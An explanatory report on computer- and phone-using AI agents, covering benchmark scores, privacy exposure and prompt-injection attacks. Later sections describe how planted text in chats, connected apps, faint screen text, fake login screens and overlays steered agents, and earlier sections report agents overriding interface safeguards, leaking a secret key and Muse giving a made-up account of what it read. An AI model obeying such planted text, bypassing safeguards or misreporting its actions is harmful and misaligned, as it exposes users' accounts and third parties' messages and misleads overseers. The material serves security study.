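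Agents have improved quickly on the OSWorld benchmark. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists results that the OSWorld team has checked. In July 2025 the best model working through the screen alone, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 43.9% of the tasks. In August 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0%. An agent from the company Intelligence Indeed, which can also write code to act on the computer, had reached 90.2% a week earlier.

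AndroidWorld, which Google researchers published in 2024, similarly tests phone agents on 116 tasks in 20 Android apps. A desktop score only roughly predicts how an agent will do on a phone, where the screen is smaller and the apps are different.

Agents do much worse on longer work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to read the rules in a PDF, match emailed receipts to bank charges, find the employee's details in an old report, and revise the claim when a new email arrives partway through.

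The benchmark's strict score counts a task only if the agent passes every checkpoint, of which there are about 27 per task. Its partial score gives credit for the checkpoints the agent passes. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 20.6% strict and 54.8% partial. The same model scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified.

Newer models have done better, according to results Steel.dev had collected by late November 2026. Its tracker had no scores yet for the latest releases, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

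| Model | Partial score | Strict score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 72.6% | Not given | Only tasks that work without internet access |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Not given | Only tasks that work without internet access |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Run by Snorkel AI, which helped build the benchmark |
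| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Run by Meta with its own control software |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June 2026) | 54.8% | 20.6% | Run by the benchmark's authors |

Small gaps in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5 scored 68.3% in Snorkel's run, 70.6% in Anthropic's, and 70.2% in the benchmark developers' run, which used only the tasks that work without internet access. Test conditions alone can therefore shift a model's score by a couple of points. The rise since June is much larger. For someone who wants to hand over a whole task, the strict score matters most, because an expense claim with the wrong amount has to be redone however many other checkpoints it passes.

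Agents are also getting faster and cheaper. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports simulations in which Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol took 75 and scored seven points lower. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in June. An agent from Simular, another of the benchmark's co-authors, later reached a strict score of 28.3% at $15.70 per task.

### The same model with and without functions

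*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested what declared functions add by giving the same model 361 of the OSWorld tasks with and without them. The 158 functions covered seven applications. With the functions available, the model could either call one or use the mouse and keyboard at each step. In VS Code, a code editor, installing an extension takes at least four steps by mouse and one by function.

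These are their results with a limit of 50 steps per task, averaged over three runs:

| Model or agent | Success, screen only | Success, with functions | Steps, screen only | Steps, with functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2.5 | 47.1% | 49.5% | 20.2 | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | 24.7 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | 40.3 | 29.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 44.8 | 32.1 |
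| Qwen2.5-VL | 13.9% | 14.8% | 30.5 | 37.2 |

Functions roughly doubled the success rates of Gemini and o3, which were poor at operating the screen. Claude Sonnet 4 and Agent-S2.5 were already much better at it and gained only two or three points, although they needed fewer steps. Qwen2.5-VL gained almost nothing and took longer, so a model also has to be good at calling functions to benefit from them.

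Jia and colleagues describe the models' use of functions as low, with a best rate of 36.3%. This rate is the share of all tasks in which the agent both succeeded and chose correctly between functions and the screen, so it can't be higher than the success rate. Claude Sonnet 4, which had the best rate, succeeded on 43.3% of tasks, so it chose correctly in about 84% of its successes. Most of the tasks that didn't count toward its 36.3% were ones it failed.

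Giving the model more functions did not always help. By default, Jia and colleagues showed the model only functions relevant to the application in use. When they showed Gemini all 158, its success rate with a 15-step limit fell from 20.5% to 15.5%. An assistant connected to hundreds of apps needs a way to narrow the list before it reaches the model.

These results may not carry over to application-scoped assistants, for two reasons. The models could always fall back on the screen, so the tests did not measure how they would perform with functions alone. Also, 72 of the functions started as code that o3 wrote to solve OSWorld tasks. Reviewers removed those that fitted only one task, but the remaining set probably suits the benchmark better than the functions that ordinary developers publish.

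The models are also from 2025. A model that already completes 86% of OSWorld through the screen can gain at most 14 percentage points, so for current models the benefit on short tasks is probably mostly saved time and money. Jia and colleagues measured neither. If every step took equally long, Claude Sonnet 4 would save about a fifth of the time.

*OSWorld 2.0* offers a rougher comparison between working through the screen and working through code, programming interfaces and files. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on the non-screen methods, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on them and about 37% on the screen. When both could send several actions at once, GPT-5.5 cost about $26 per task and Opus $34. Their partial scores were almost equal, but Opus finished more tasks, 18.2% against 13.0%. Because these are different models, the difference may have nothing to do with how much each used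 the screen.

In one task, GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to a workbook with a protected row. It took the shortcut of editing the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote the row. A declared function would have run inside the spreadsheet program, which could have blocked the change.

### How errors add up over a long task

Suppose that each step succeeds 98% of the time and that a single failure ruins the task. A task of *n* steps then succeeds with probability 0.98ⁿ:

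- 30 steps on the screen: 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%
- 5 function calls: 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, or 90%

With the same error rate per step, a model would fail almost half of the long tasks and a tenth of the short ones.

The formula is only a rough guide. An agent that opens the wrong menu can notice and go back. If it repairs half of its errors, the effective success rate per step is 99%, and the two results become 74% and 95%. Errors are also not independent. An agent that misreads the request will go wrong at many steps of that task and perhaps at none in the next one. When errors cluster this way, more tasks finish without an error than the formula predicts.

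But agents can also do worse on real long tasks than the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified at about 30 steps per task, which works out to 99.4% success per step. In *OSWorld 2.0* it averaged 190 steps per task when it took one action at a time. The formula predicts a success rate of about 32% (0.994¹⁹⁰), but the model finished 18.5% of tasks. The extra failures probably come from difficulties that short tasks don't have. Agents forgot constraints they had read early on, missed messages that arrived while they were working, and guessed when they should have asked the user. Every model also spent less than 7% of its effort on recovery and repair.

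Agents do much worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Some quick tasks are also hard for agents. On a hotel booking page with a moving pop-up, a person closes the pop-up without thinking. The agent works from a screenshot, and the close button has moved by the time it clicks.

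A function call requires the model to pick the right function, fill in its inputs and carry the result to the next call, so assuming a 98% chance of success for each call is too simple. On tasks that called for four rounds of function calls, Jia and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 completed none through the screen and 16.7% with functions. The formula would give 92% for four calls. The difficulty of the tasks explains part of the low figure, but Jia and colleagues suspect that models also find it harder to combine functions than to combine clicks.

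### Tasks in one app and tasks across several

A task that stays inside one app doesn't need an OS-wide agent if the app has a good assistant. The case for wider access depends on errands that span several apps, like the restaurant one.

In *OSWorld 2.0*, 64.8% of the tasks need at least two apps or services. Agents opened an average of 2.44 per task, compared with 1.35 in the original OSWorld. These figures don't measure how often ordinary users need several apps, because the benchmark deliberately targets complicated workflows and a small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks.

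It is also hard to tell how much of the difficulty comes from crossing between apps. The benchmark doesn't break down its main results by number of apps, and comparing it with the original OSWorld can't isolate the effect, because the newer tasks are also about 48 times longer. The individual failures are more informative. In the expense claim, agents lost exact amounts and other details when moving between applications. In the purchase-order task, Claude Opus 4.7 left the workbook intact but missed an approval recorded in Salesforce, the customer-management service.

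Single-app tasks can be just as difficult. In one, agents had to rebuild a metal bracket in FreeCAD, a part-design program, from an engineering drawing. They produced brackets that looked right but had the wrong dimensions.

An assistant that used only functions would still have to carry the expense amounts between apps in the model's context. It would be less likely to misread a number on the screen or click in the wrong place, but it would be stuck whenever an app lacked a function it needed. Jia and colleagues had no functions for GIMP or the Thunderbird email program, and on 111 of their 361 tasks they judged that no available function would make the work more efficient. The restaurant errand is short, so an OS-wide agent's chance of completing it is probably closer to the scores on OSWorld than to those on *OSWorld 2.0*.

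### Harmful mistakes without an attacker

An agent that fails may leave the work undone, or it may do damage along the way. *OSWorld 2.0* includes checks for harmful side effects in some of its tasks. Some agents caused harm even though nobody had tried to trick them. One pushed a software project to GitLab, a code-sharing service, along with a secret API key stored in one of the project's files. Another noticed that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, and filled the disk.

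All 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also reviewed for cases in which an agent forced its way past an obstacle. Agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. Much of this may have been harmless, since reading a value from a web page's internal data can give the same answer as reading it on the page. But bypassing the interface also lets an agent skip warnings that the developer put on the screen. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery messages.

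OpenAI has compared models on tasks that testers picked because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. The failure rates, without the extra protections that its products normally apply, were:

- GPT-6 Astra: 2.4%
- Claude Fable 5.1: 9.5%
- Claude Opus 5: 11.5%
- Claude Fable 5: 18.3%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 22.0%

Because of how the testers chose the tasks, these rates are surely higher than a user would see in everyday work, but they are useful for comparing models. Astra's rate is about a ninth of Sol's 22.0%. Auto-review, a safeguard outside the model that can refuse an agent's action, lowered Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%.

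The harm a mistake can do depends on what the agent can access. Huang and colleagues point out that one wrong operation on a live desktop can overwrite a document, delete a folder or change system settings, and that the damage may spread across files, open programs and browser profiles. They propose saving a version of the whole workspace so that the user can go back to it. This would restore a deleted folder but would not unsend a message.

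Giving a model only an app's functions limits the damage any one call can do. A ride app's booking function can send a car to the wrong address, but it can't delete a folder. This doesn't make wrong calls less frequent. Jia and colleagues didn't measure harm, so we can't tell from their results whether models make fewer damaging mistakes when they call functions than when they operate the screen.

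## Data and logged-in accounts an OS-wide agent can reach

An OS-wide agent can expose private data even without an attacker. Suppose the user hands the restaurant errand to an agent on a phone right after a medical appointment.

1. The agent takes a screenshot of the chat to find the address. The image also shows the rest of the visible conversation, and all of it goes into the model's context.
2. The agent opens the ride app and types in the address. The ride company now has it, as the user intended.
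3. The ride app displays the pickup point, which it has worked out from the phone's location: "Riverside Fertility Clinic". The next screenshot adds this to the context.
4. The agent goes back to the chat to report the arrival time. A model that is trying to be helpful might write, "Leaving Riverside Fertility Clinic now, with you by 7:10."

An agent asked to send a friend a time in a chat app may also mention the clinic the user is visiting. Many models would leave the clinic out, as a person would, but the operating system doesn't check the reply because the chat app receives it as ordinary typed text. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025), by Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, warns of this kind of leak and traces it to models that draw on the screen, files and memory with no boundary between them. An agent can also infer a user's medical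 or employment history by combining search results, open files and whatever is on the screen.

A phone with 40 apps has 40 × 39 = 1,560 possible one-way flows between apps, by the same count that gave ninety routes between ten connected apps. The restaurant errand needs two of them. Most of the others never happen when the user has to create each one by hand. An agent with access to all 40 apps can use any of these flows after at most 40 approvals, or after one if the user has switched on an accessibility service.

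This figure counts possible flows, and many are harmless because apps such as calculators hold little sensitive data. Capping the number of apps quickly reduces the number of flows. Android's Computer Control allows six apps in one session, which have only 30 flows between them. But that limit holds only if the assistant carries nothing over from one session to the next.

### What the agent keeps

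Many assistants carry information from one session to the next. They keep a record of each conversation, and some also keep a *memory*, a store of facts about the user that the model receives in later conversations. The clinic's name could then turn up on Friday when the agent fills in a form for an insurer, even though no single session involved both the ride app and the insurer.

Deleting a message doesn't remove copies of it in saved screenshots. Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows takes a snapshot of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for things they have seen. Privacy International cites an analysis of the 2024 version by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who found that messages stayed in Recall's database after the user had deleted them from the messaging app. Microsoft then encrypted the database and made the feature optional. When Beaumont tested it again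 in April 2025, it still captured messages that the sender had set to disappear. Recall doesn't operate apps, but an agent that saved its screenshots would have the same problem.

Privacy International also worries about what an assistant can infer by combining sources. A music service may record that a user is listening to a playlist called "depressing songs". An assistant could compare this with the day's text messages and their senders to work out how the user feels and why. Privacy International asks whether an assistant keeps this information after the user withdraws its access.

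Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reports that ChatGPT's Mac app keeps conversations on the computer by default. If a user chooses to store a conversation in the cloud, any text messages in it may stay there until the user deletes them, and ChatGPT may draw on them for its memories. Turning off the Mac permission would stop ChatGPT from reading more messages, but the user would probably have to delete the stored conversations separately.

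### Accounts left open

In the restaurant errand, the agent needed no password because the ride app's session was already open. Jones and colleagues describe this as typical. The agent works inside the user's logged-in session, with the user's cookies and often a lasting memory. It doesn't have to log in again between tasks, and nothing restricts it to the part of an account that a task requires. An agent booking a car can also change the account's phone number, read the trip history or add a payment card, unless the ride company asks for the password again.

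An agent that can read an open email account could also get into accounts where the user isn't logged in, because most services let people reset a password through an emailed link. A browser that fills in saved passwords could give it similar access. An agent wouldn't necessarily use either method, but agents in *OSWorld 2.0* often worked around obstacles, and an agent might do the same with an expired login.

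Many services add a second check after the password, a one-time code sent by text message, email or notification, because a thief who has only the password can't see the user's phone. An OS-wide agent on that phone can open the messages app and read the code, so it can pass a check meant to confirm that the user is present. Since version 15, Android has tried to detect these codes and hide them from most apps that read notifications, but this doesn't stop an agent from reading them in the messages app.

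Notifications can also contain private messages. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal posts by Meta employees about Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer her sister's message on the encrypted messaging service Signal. She said she had not given Muse access to other apps. Signal encrypts messages sent between phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt them for display, and a notification can include the readable text.

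A colleague replied that he had found Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default. Meta disputes this. Its spokesperson said that users have to opt in to notification access and that the setting isn't specific to Muse (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'*). Android normally makes users turn on this access in the settings, which supports Meta's account. But the spokesperson also said that employees use different versions of Muse from the public, so the colleague may have been describing a version that ordinary users don't have.

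### Whose action it was

A service that receives a booking from an agent normally can't tell that the user didn't make it. When Jones and colleagues tested Operator, then OpenAI's browser agent, a deceptive page caused it to make a click that submitted a payment form inside a logged-in session. The resulting records looked the same as if the user had clicked. A click on an ordinary page would have left the same kind of record.

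When an agent operates an app through its screen, the app's company may be unable to tell the agent's mistakes from the user's own choices. Suppose a user complains to a ride company about an expensive trip to the wrong suburb. The company's records show the right account, the right phone and a tap on "Book". These records would fit an agent that misread the address, but also a user who changed plans and wants a refund. The agent's maker may have a record that would settle the question, but the ride company can't see it. By contrast, when an assistant calls a declared function on Android, the phone records which assistant called which app.

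Jones and colleagues also warn that an agent with a memory may assume a permission still applies after the task it was given for has ended. For example, if a user says "just pay, don't ask me" about Tuesday's taxi, the agent might also pay for Friday's hotel without asking.

### How much authority a task uses

Most of an agent's access is unnecessary for any one task. Huang and colleagues found that the desktop agent Agent S3, running on a Linux machine, left about three quarters of the system calls unused and opened orders of magnitude fewer files than it could have. If "orders of magnitude" means a factor of 100, the agent didn't open 99% of the files it could access.

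People doing the same tasks used about as little. They have always had far more access to their own computers than any one task requires, which does little harm when they use it themselves. An OS-wide agent inherits that access, and Huang and colleagues conclude that giving it the whole system is unnecessary and risky.

But we can learn little from the measurement about accounts, which matter more for privacy, because an OSWorld test machine doesn't have the logins a person builds up over years. On a real laptop with 30 open sessions, a restaurant booking might use one. One of the 29 unneeded sessions might be the user's email, which can be used to get into many other accounts.

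Agents that try several plans at once make access beyond what a task needs more dangerous. Huang and colleagues' TClone copies the whole workspace so that an agent can pursue different plans in parallel and keep the best result. Each copy includes the browser's cookies, so it can act in the user's accounts. If three copies try to reserve a table, the restaurant could receive three reservations, and discarding two of the copies wouldn't cancel their reservations. Huang and colleagues say that safe parallel work therefore needs controls on actions that affect the outside world, such as sending messages and submitting forms.

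### The dispute over Muse and a journalist's messages

In the autumn of 2026, a journalist and Meta disagreed publicly about whether Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, had read private messages without permission. Muse is meant for tasks such as cancelling unused subscriptions or negotiating better prices. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a separate component, Sentinel, allows each action Muse suggests, blocks it or requires the user's approval. Users can give Muse read-only access to a service, and can limit a permission to one task or a period of time. Meta's executives said they were wary of asking for approval too often, because people then start to approve requests without thinking.

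The messages in the dispute were on a Mac. North Pole Security's *Protect iMessage Database from Unauthorized Access* (2026) explains that macOS keeps a user's whole message history in one database file and can block new applications from opening it. An app can open the file if the user gives it Full Disk Access, a permission that lets backup programs and similar tools read nearly everything on the computer. Programs run from inside that app can then read the file too. For example, if a user has given Full Disk Access to a terminal, the window for typing commands, a program started there can read the messages without asking for permission itself.

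Jason Aten, a columnist at the business magazine *Inc.*, wrote in late September that Muse had read his private messages although he had never asked it to. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reports that Aten claimed Muse had accessed and uploaded his Messages database. Aten said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found the connection switched on in Muse's settings.

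Meta denied that Muse had done this without consent. Its spokesperson Andy Stone said Muse can read Apple Messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple to tighten Mac prompts when AI agents seek full-disk access* (2026). He added that users can withdraw the permission at any time.

Two developers then tested whether Aten's account was possible. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding test code to his own Mac app, which, like Muse, runs without a sandbox. The code tried to open the Messages database, and macOS blocked it. He then tried to have his app control Terminal, Apple's command-line program, to see whether an agent could use another app's Full Disk Access. macOS displayed an approval prompt, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed. Heer reports that Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the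 events Aten described and concluded that if Muse did upload the database, Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point.

These tests make it unlikely that Muse read the database without ever having Full Disk Access. They don't show what happened on Aten's Mac, and Reece says it is very hard to reconstruct that now. Heer, who found Aten's description confusing, reads the follow-up column as suggesting that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read the messages afterwards. Heer says this would point to a possible security problem in macOS. A simpler possibility, which nobody has confirmed, is that Muse copied the messages while it had access and used the copy later. Stone says users can withdraw the permission, but doing so wouldn't delete a copy.

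It is also unclear why the Messages connector was on when Aten said he had declined it. He may have switched it on by mistake, or Muse's setup may have been misleading or faulty. The macOS tests can't settle this, because the connector is a setting inside Muse.

The tests also covered only the database file. An agent with the Screen Recording and Accessibility permissions could open the Messages app and read conversations off the screen without Full Disk Access. Meta says Muse needs both permissions to work on a Mac on the user's behalf. Aten's complaint was about the database, but a user who wants to keep an agent out of private messages also has to consider the screen.

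Muse initially told Aten that it had read his notifications, an explanation Reece says it made up. When a user asks an agent what it has read, the model generates a plausible answer that may be unrelated to what the software did. Only a record kept outside the model could reliably show what the agent read.

The same problem came up in the internal posts at Meta. An employee who used Muse for fishing weather received a message from it giving balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was sending him someone else's data. A member of Meta's AI team replied that Muse appeared to be hallucinating (inventing) the figures because of built-in prompts that encourage it to start conversations. Ma reports that the out-of-context messages were confirmed as hallucinations. The explanation is plausible, since language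 models do invent precise figures, but it came from Meta. The reports also led several US states to investigate under Montana's attorney general, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026).

Apple responded to the wider problem on 2 October by announcing tighter controls on Full Disk Access.

### People who never agreed

The people who wrote to Aten had not consented, even if he had knowingly given Muse every permission. Even Android's multi-party consent rule doesn't require the agreement of the friend whose messages are in the chat.

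In August 2026, OpenAI released a Messages plugin for ChatGPT on the Mac that can search old texts, summarise group chats, and draft and send replies. Sataua reports that the user has to install it and approve the Accessibility, Full Disk Access, and AppleScript permissions. OpenAI says that ChatGPT reads messages only when a request calls for them and doesn't build an index of the whole history. The plugin asks its user clearly for access, but it doesn't ask or notify the other people in the conversations.

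Paul Walsh, a security specialist, told Sataua that the plugin can work like spyware against people who depend on private communication. Encryption still protects their messages in transit, but another company's software can read them at the other end. Dave Richardson of the mobile security company Lookout thought "spyware" was too strong a word, because the feature is off until the user turns it on, but he agreed that it gives up many of the benefits of encryption. Richardson's distinction is a good one for the user, but it makes much less difference to the person at the other end of the chat, who didn't turn anything on.

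An assistant with standing access to messages can search years of conversations in response to one question, including conversations that both people have forgotten. People could always forward a private message, take a screenshot of it, or paste it into a chatbot, but each of those involves a decision about that message. Heer points to another long-standing leak, which is that iPhone backups in Apple's iCloud include messages by default in a form that Apple can decrypt. A person who turns on stronger encryption can still be exposed by a friend who hasn't.

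Group chats increase the exposure because one member's agent can read everyone's messages. Suppose each person independently has a 10% chance of using an agent that can read their messages. For any member of a group of ten, including one who avoids such agents, the chance that at least one of the other nine uses one is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%.

Memory raises a further concern because an agent can build up information about people who have never used it. Citing a *TIME* magazine investigation, Walsh writes in *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (Walsh, 2026) that Muse builds detailed profiles of people in its users' lives, including people who have never installed it, and updates the profiles hourly. Walsh is a severe critic of Meta, and "surveillance network" is his judgement. But an assistant also needs to remember the user's family and friends to know who "my sister"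 is or which friend is vegetarian.

Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, puts the number of Meta users who could contribute to Muse's memory at 3.9 billion. That is an upper limit, far above the roughly 10 million downloads Muse had by November. The number of people in Muse's memory is probably in between, since each user knows many others. Users can change Muse's settings to control what it may read, but friends who have never installed it have no such settings and may not know there is anything to change.

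## Hostile content in one app that makes an agent act in another

The leaks described so far needed no attacker. But an OS-wide agent also reads text that other people wrote, such as messages, web pages and emails, and acts with the user's accounts. Someone who can get text onto the user's screen may be able to direct what the agent does with those accounts.

### Hardy's compiler

Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, after the programmer Norman Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could use a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so Tymshare let it write files there, whoever was running it. Tymshare kept its billing records in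 the same folder.

The compiler also let customers name a file for its debugging output. One customer entered the name of the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked only the compiler's rights, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every program in the story followed its rules. The compiler had power from two sources, the company for the statistics and the customer for the output, and no way to tell the operating system which one it was using for which file. An OS-wide agent is in much the same position:

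| Part | Hardy's compiler | An agent on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| The deputy | The compiler | The agent |
| Its powers | Writing to the system folder | Tapping and typing in any app, with the user's open sessions |
| Who lacks those powers | The customer | Whoever wrote the text on the screen |
| What that person supplies | A file name | A message, a web page or an email |
| What the person reaches | The billing records | Any app the agent can operate |
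| The check that passes | The compiler may write to this folder | The user has logged in to this app |

An agent is in a worse position than Hardy's compiler in two ways. Hardy's customer had to run the compiler himself, whereas the user starts the agent and the attacker only has to get some text in front of it. The customer could also supply only a file name, while an attacker can ask an agent for anything that fits in a sentence. Wang and colleagues add that agents differ from the older cases because a model's decision depends on wording the attacker partly controls and can vary from one attempt to the next. An attack that fails once may therefore work later with no change to the software.

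### A message that reaches into another app

Suppose someone has taken over the friend's chat account. The message with the restaurant's address now has an extra line asking any AI assistant that reads it for something from the user's email. The user doesn't scroll far enough to see that line, and asks the agent to book the car and reply with the arrival time.

The agent's screenshot of the chat puts the extra line into the model's context along with the address. If the model treats the line as part of the task, the agent opens the email app, finds the requested information, goes back to the chat and types it into the reply.

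The sender has no access to the user's email, but the user has approved the agent and is logged in to the email app. The reply also looks like the user's own message, so the phone's normal checks all pass. A stranger could try the same attack by posting a review on the restaurant's page, without taking over anyone's account.

Zou and colleagues observed a milder version on a phone running Doubao, ByteDance's assistant. They asked it to check a recent email, which contained a phishing link. Doubao clicked the link without checking where it led. When the link failed to open inside the email app, Doubao copied the address and opened it in the browser. The email contained no instruction aimed at an AI, and plenty of people click phishing links too, but a person might have given up when the link didn't work.

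In another of their tests, the user asked Doubao to forward the latest message to a contact. The message contained a verification code, and Doubao passed it on. The user had asked for this, so it wasn't an attack, but it suggests that Doubao had no separate check that would stop a code from leaving the phone if the request came from somewhere else.

Planted content can also cause more than one wrong action. Jones and colleagues describe an attack that got an agent to run untrusted code through a series of steps that each looked harmless. They also got agents to skip the required request for confirmation before a risky action. Any confirmation that the model itself has to trigger has this weakness. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about phone agents, noting that if false text on the screen leads the model to classify a payment as routine, nothing triggers a confirmation request.

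### Assistants that only call functions

Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT with connected apps and found that it could fail in the same way, even though it is limited to declared functions and never looks at another app's screen.

In one threat model, an attacker publishes a useful-looking ChatGPT app, gets it through OpenAI's review, and persuades the user to connect it. The attacker has no access to OpenAI's servers or the user's device. Once connected, the app can post messages into the conversation. Legitimate apps do this too; for example, a language-learning app asks the model to write a review sentence after each quiz. Of the 888 apps in the directory, 75 used the feature. The messages stay in the shared context, so the model takes them into account at every later turn.

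Wang and colleagues built a malicious app that finds tourist attractions and a harmless one that searches for hotels. When the user asked for viewpoints near Tokyo, the attractions app returned a genuine list and planted a message about a change of destination. When the user later asked for hotels, the model searched the hotel app for Osaka. In a more aggressive version, the planted message made the model call the hotel app immediately, although the user hadn't asked for a hotel.

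The attractions app cannot call the hotel app, because ChatGPT keeps the two apps' code separate and only the model can call functions in both. The model is therefore the deputy, and the hotel app responds to what looks like an ordinary request.

Both versions of the attack worked on all six models that Wang and colleagues tried, from OpenAI o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording because it treated the app's messages as if the user had written them. The study records whether each attack succeeded on each model but not how often, so an attack that works half the time would look the same as one that always works. The tests used the researchers' own simple apps, and OpenAI has since replaced the models with the GPT-6 series.

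ChatGPT also accepted two undocumented settings on these messages. One hid the message from the user, and the other gave it the same priority as OpenAI's own instructions. Wang and colleagues found neither setting in use in the 806 app interfaces they analysed, and their basic attack works without them. They reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled it outside the scope of its bug bounty programme, which treats prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour, and the settings still worked in May.

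Removing the messaging feature would close only one route. The model also reads each function's description and the data the function returns. Instructions planted in a function's description affected GPT-5.5 Thinking's behaviour. Instructions planted in returned data also reached the model, but it ignored them in every variant tried.

This matters for the restaurant errand because a chat connector would deliver the friend's message as returned data. The study is good evidence that one malicious connected app can misdirect another, but weaker evidence that a hostile message inside a legitimate app would do so. OpenAI's results for a slightly newer model are less reassuring. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks typed directly into the chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, but those that arrived through tools and outside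 content succeeded more often.

Declared functions don't restore the old separation between apps. When one Android app sends data to another, the system checks who is sending it and whether the receiver allows it, then delivers the contents without interpreting them, so the contents can't change the system's decision. A model can't pass on a hotel's address or summarise an email without processing the words, and those words can influence what it does next. Checking the type of each input doesn't help much, since an attacker who gets the model to enter Osaka instead of Tokyo has still supplied a valid city.

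Functions limit what a successful attack can reach. The hotel app in the study could only search, so the worst it could do was show the wrong hotels. In the restaurant errand, an assistant connected only to the chat and ride apps can't fetch anything from the user's email, but a malicious message could still make it send the car to the wrong place. With an OS-wide agent, the same message could lead to actions in any logged-in app. Restricting an assistant to functions doesn't necessarily make the model less likely to obey the attacker.

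The victim would have trouble working out what had happened. Someone who receives a list of hotels in the wrong city will probably blame the hotel app or assume that ChatGPT made a mistake. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that ChatGPT could also save a planted instruction to its long-term memory, where it might keep working after the user disconnected the malicious app.

App review is unlikely to catch such apps reliably. An app can fetch its message text from the developer's server while it runs, so the developer can change it to hostile text after OpenAI has approved the app.

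### A malicious app on the same phone

Zhang and colleagues studied a different attacker, one who has already got a malicious app onto the user's Android phone. The phone isn't rooted (modified to give apps full control), and the malicious app has at most permissions that users commonly grant to utility apps. The targets were five agents that work through the Android Debug Bridge: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Zhang and colleagues tried seven attacks, with 20 trials of each per agent:

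| Attack | What the malicious app needs | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Text too faint for a person to notice | Permission to draw over other apps | All five |
| Text hidden behind the screen's rounded corners | Permission to draw over other apps | All five |
| A fake login screen | An accessibility service | All five |
| Changing a screenshot before the agent collects it | Access to shared storage | All except MobA |
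| Intercepting text that the agent sends to the phone | No permission | Open-AutoGLM, MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 |
| Reading text as the agent enters it | An accessibility service | All five |
| Running a command on the connected computer | Depends on how the attacker's text gets in | All except Open-AutoGLM |

Where an attack applied, it succeeded in nearly every trial, but "success" means different things in different rows. For the faint text, the planted words were a harmless phrase, and an attack succeeded if the model could read them. The tests of hidden corner text and altered screenshots also measured whether the model recognised the planted content. A model can read an instruction without following it, so these near-perfect scores show only that the attacker's content reaches the model. The fake login screen is more worrying because all five agents entered the user's credentials in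 all 20 trials.

Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated one attack from start to finish. The user asked AppAgent to send a WeChat message to Alice. The malicious app planted false instructions in what AppAgent saw, and AppAgent then ran a command on the user's computer. The command only created a file, but the attack had crossed from a sandboxed phone app to a different machine. The last step depended on an ordinary programming error, because AppAgent inserted the model's text into a computer command without making it safe. Open-AutoGLM encodes the text and was not vulnerable.

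Several of the attacks depend on controlling a phone from a computer with debugging tools, which commercial assistants such as Gemini and Doubao don't do. Reading typed text through an accessibility service works on people as well as agents. A malicious app with an accessibility service can already operate the user's other apps, so it gains relatively little from tricking an agent. Attacks that need weaker permissions are therefore more important.

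The faint-text result is the most likely to carry over. Zhang and colleagues tested six vision models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and each read the text in at least 18 of 20 trials at every level of faintness. The researchers also hid an image in slight colour changes that models could detect but people couldn't. They suggest that an attacker could send such an image through a messaging app without needing malware on the victim's phone. Messaging services often compress images, which might destroy the hidden pattern, but an attacker could try several.

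A separate display for the agent doesn't prevent this sort of deception. Zou and colleagues gave a malicious helper app an accessibility service and permission to draw over other apps. The app waited until Doubao had opened Gmail on its virtual display, then showed a fake slow-network notice only on that display. Doubao pressed the notice's "Refresh" button. A user looking at the phone's own screen would have seen nothing unusual.

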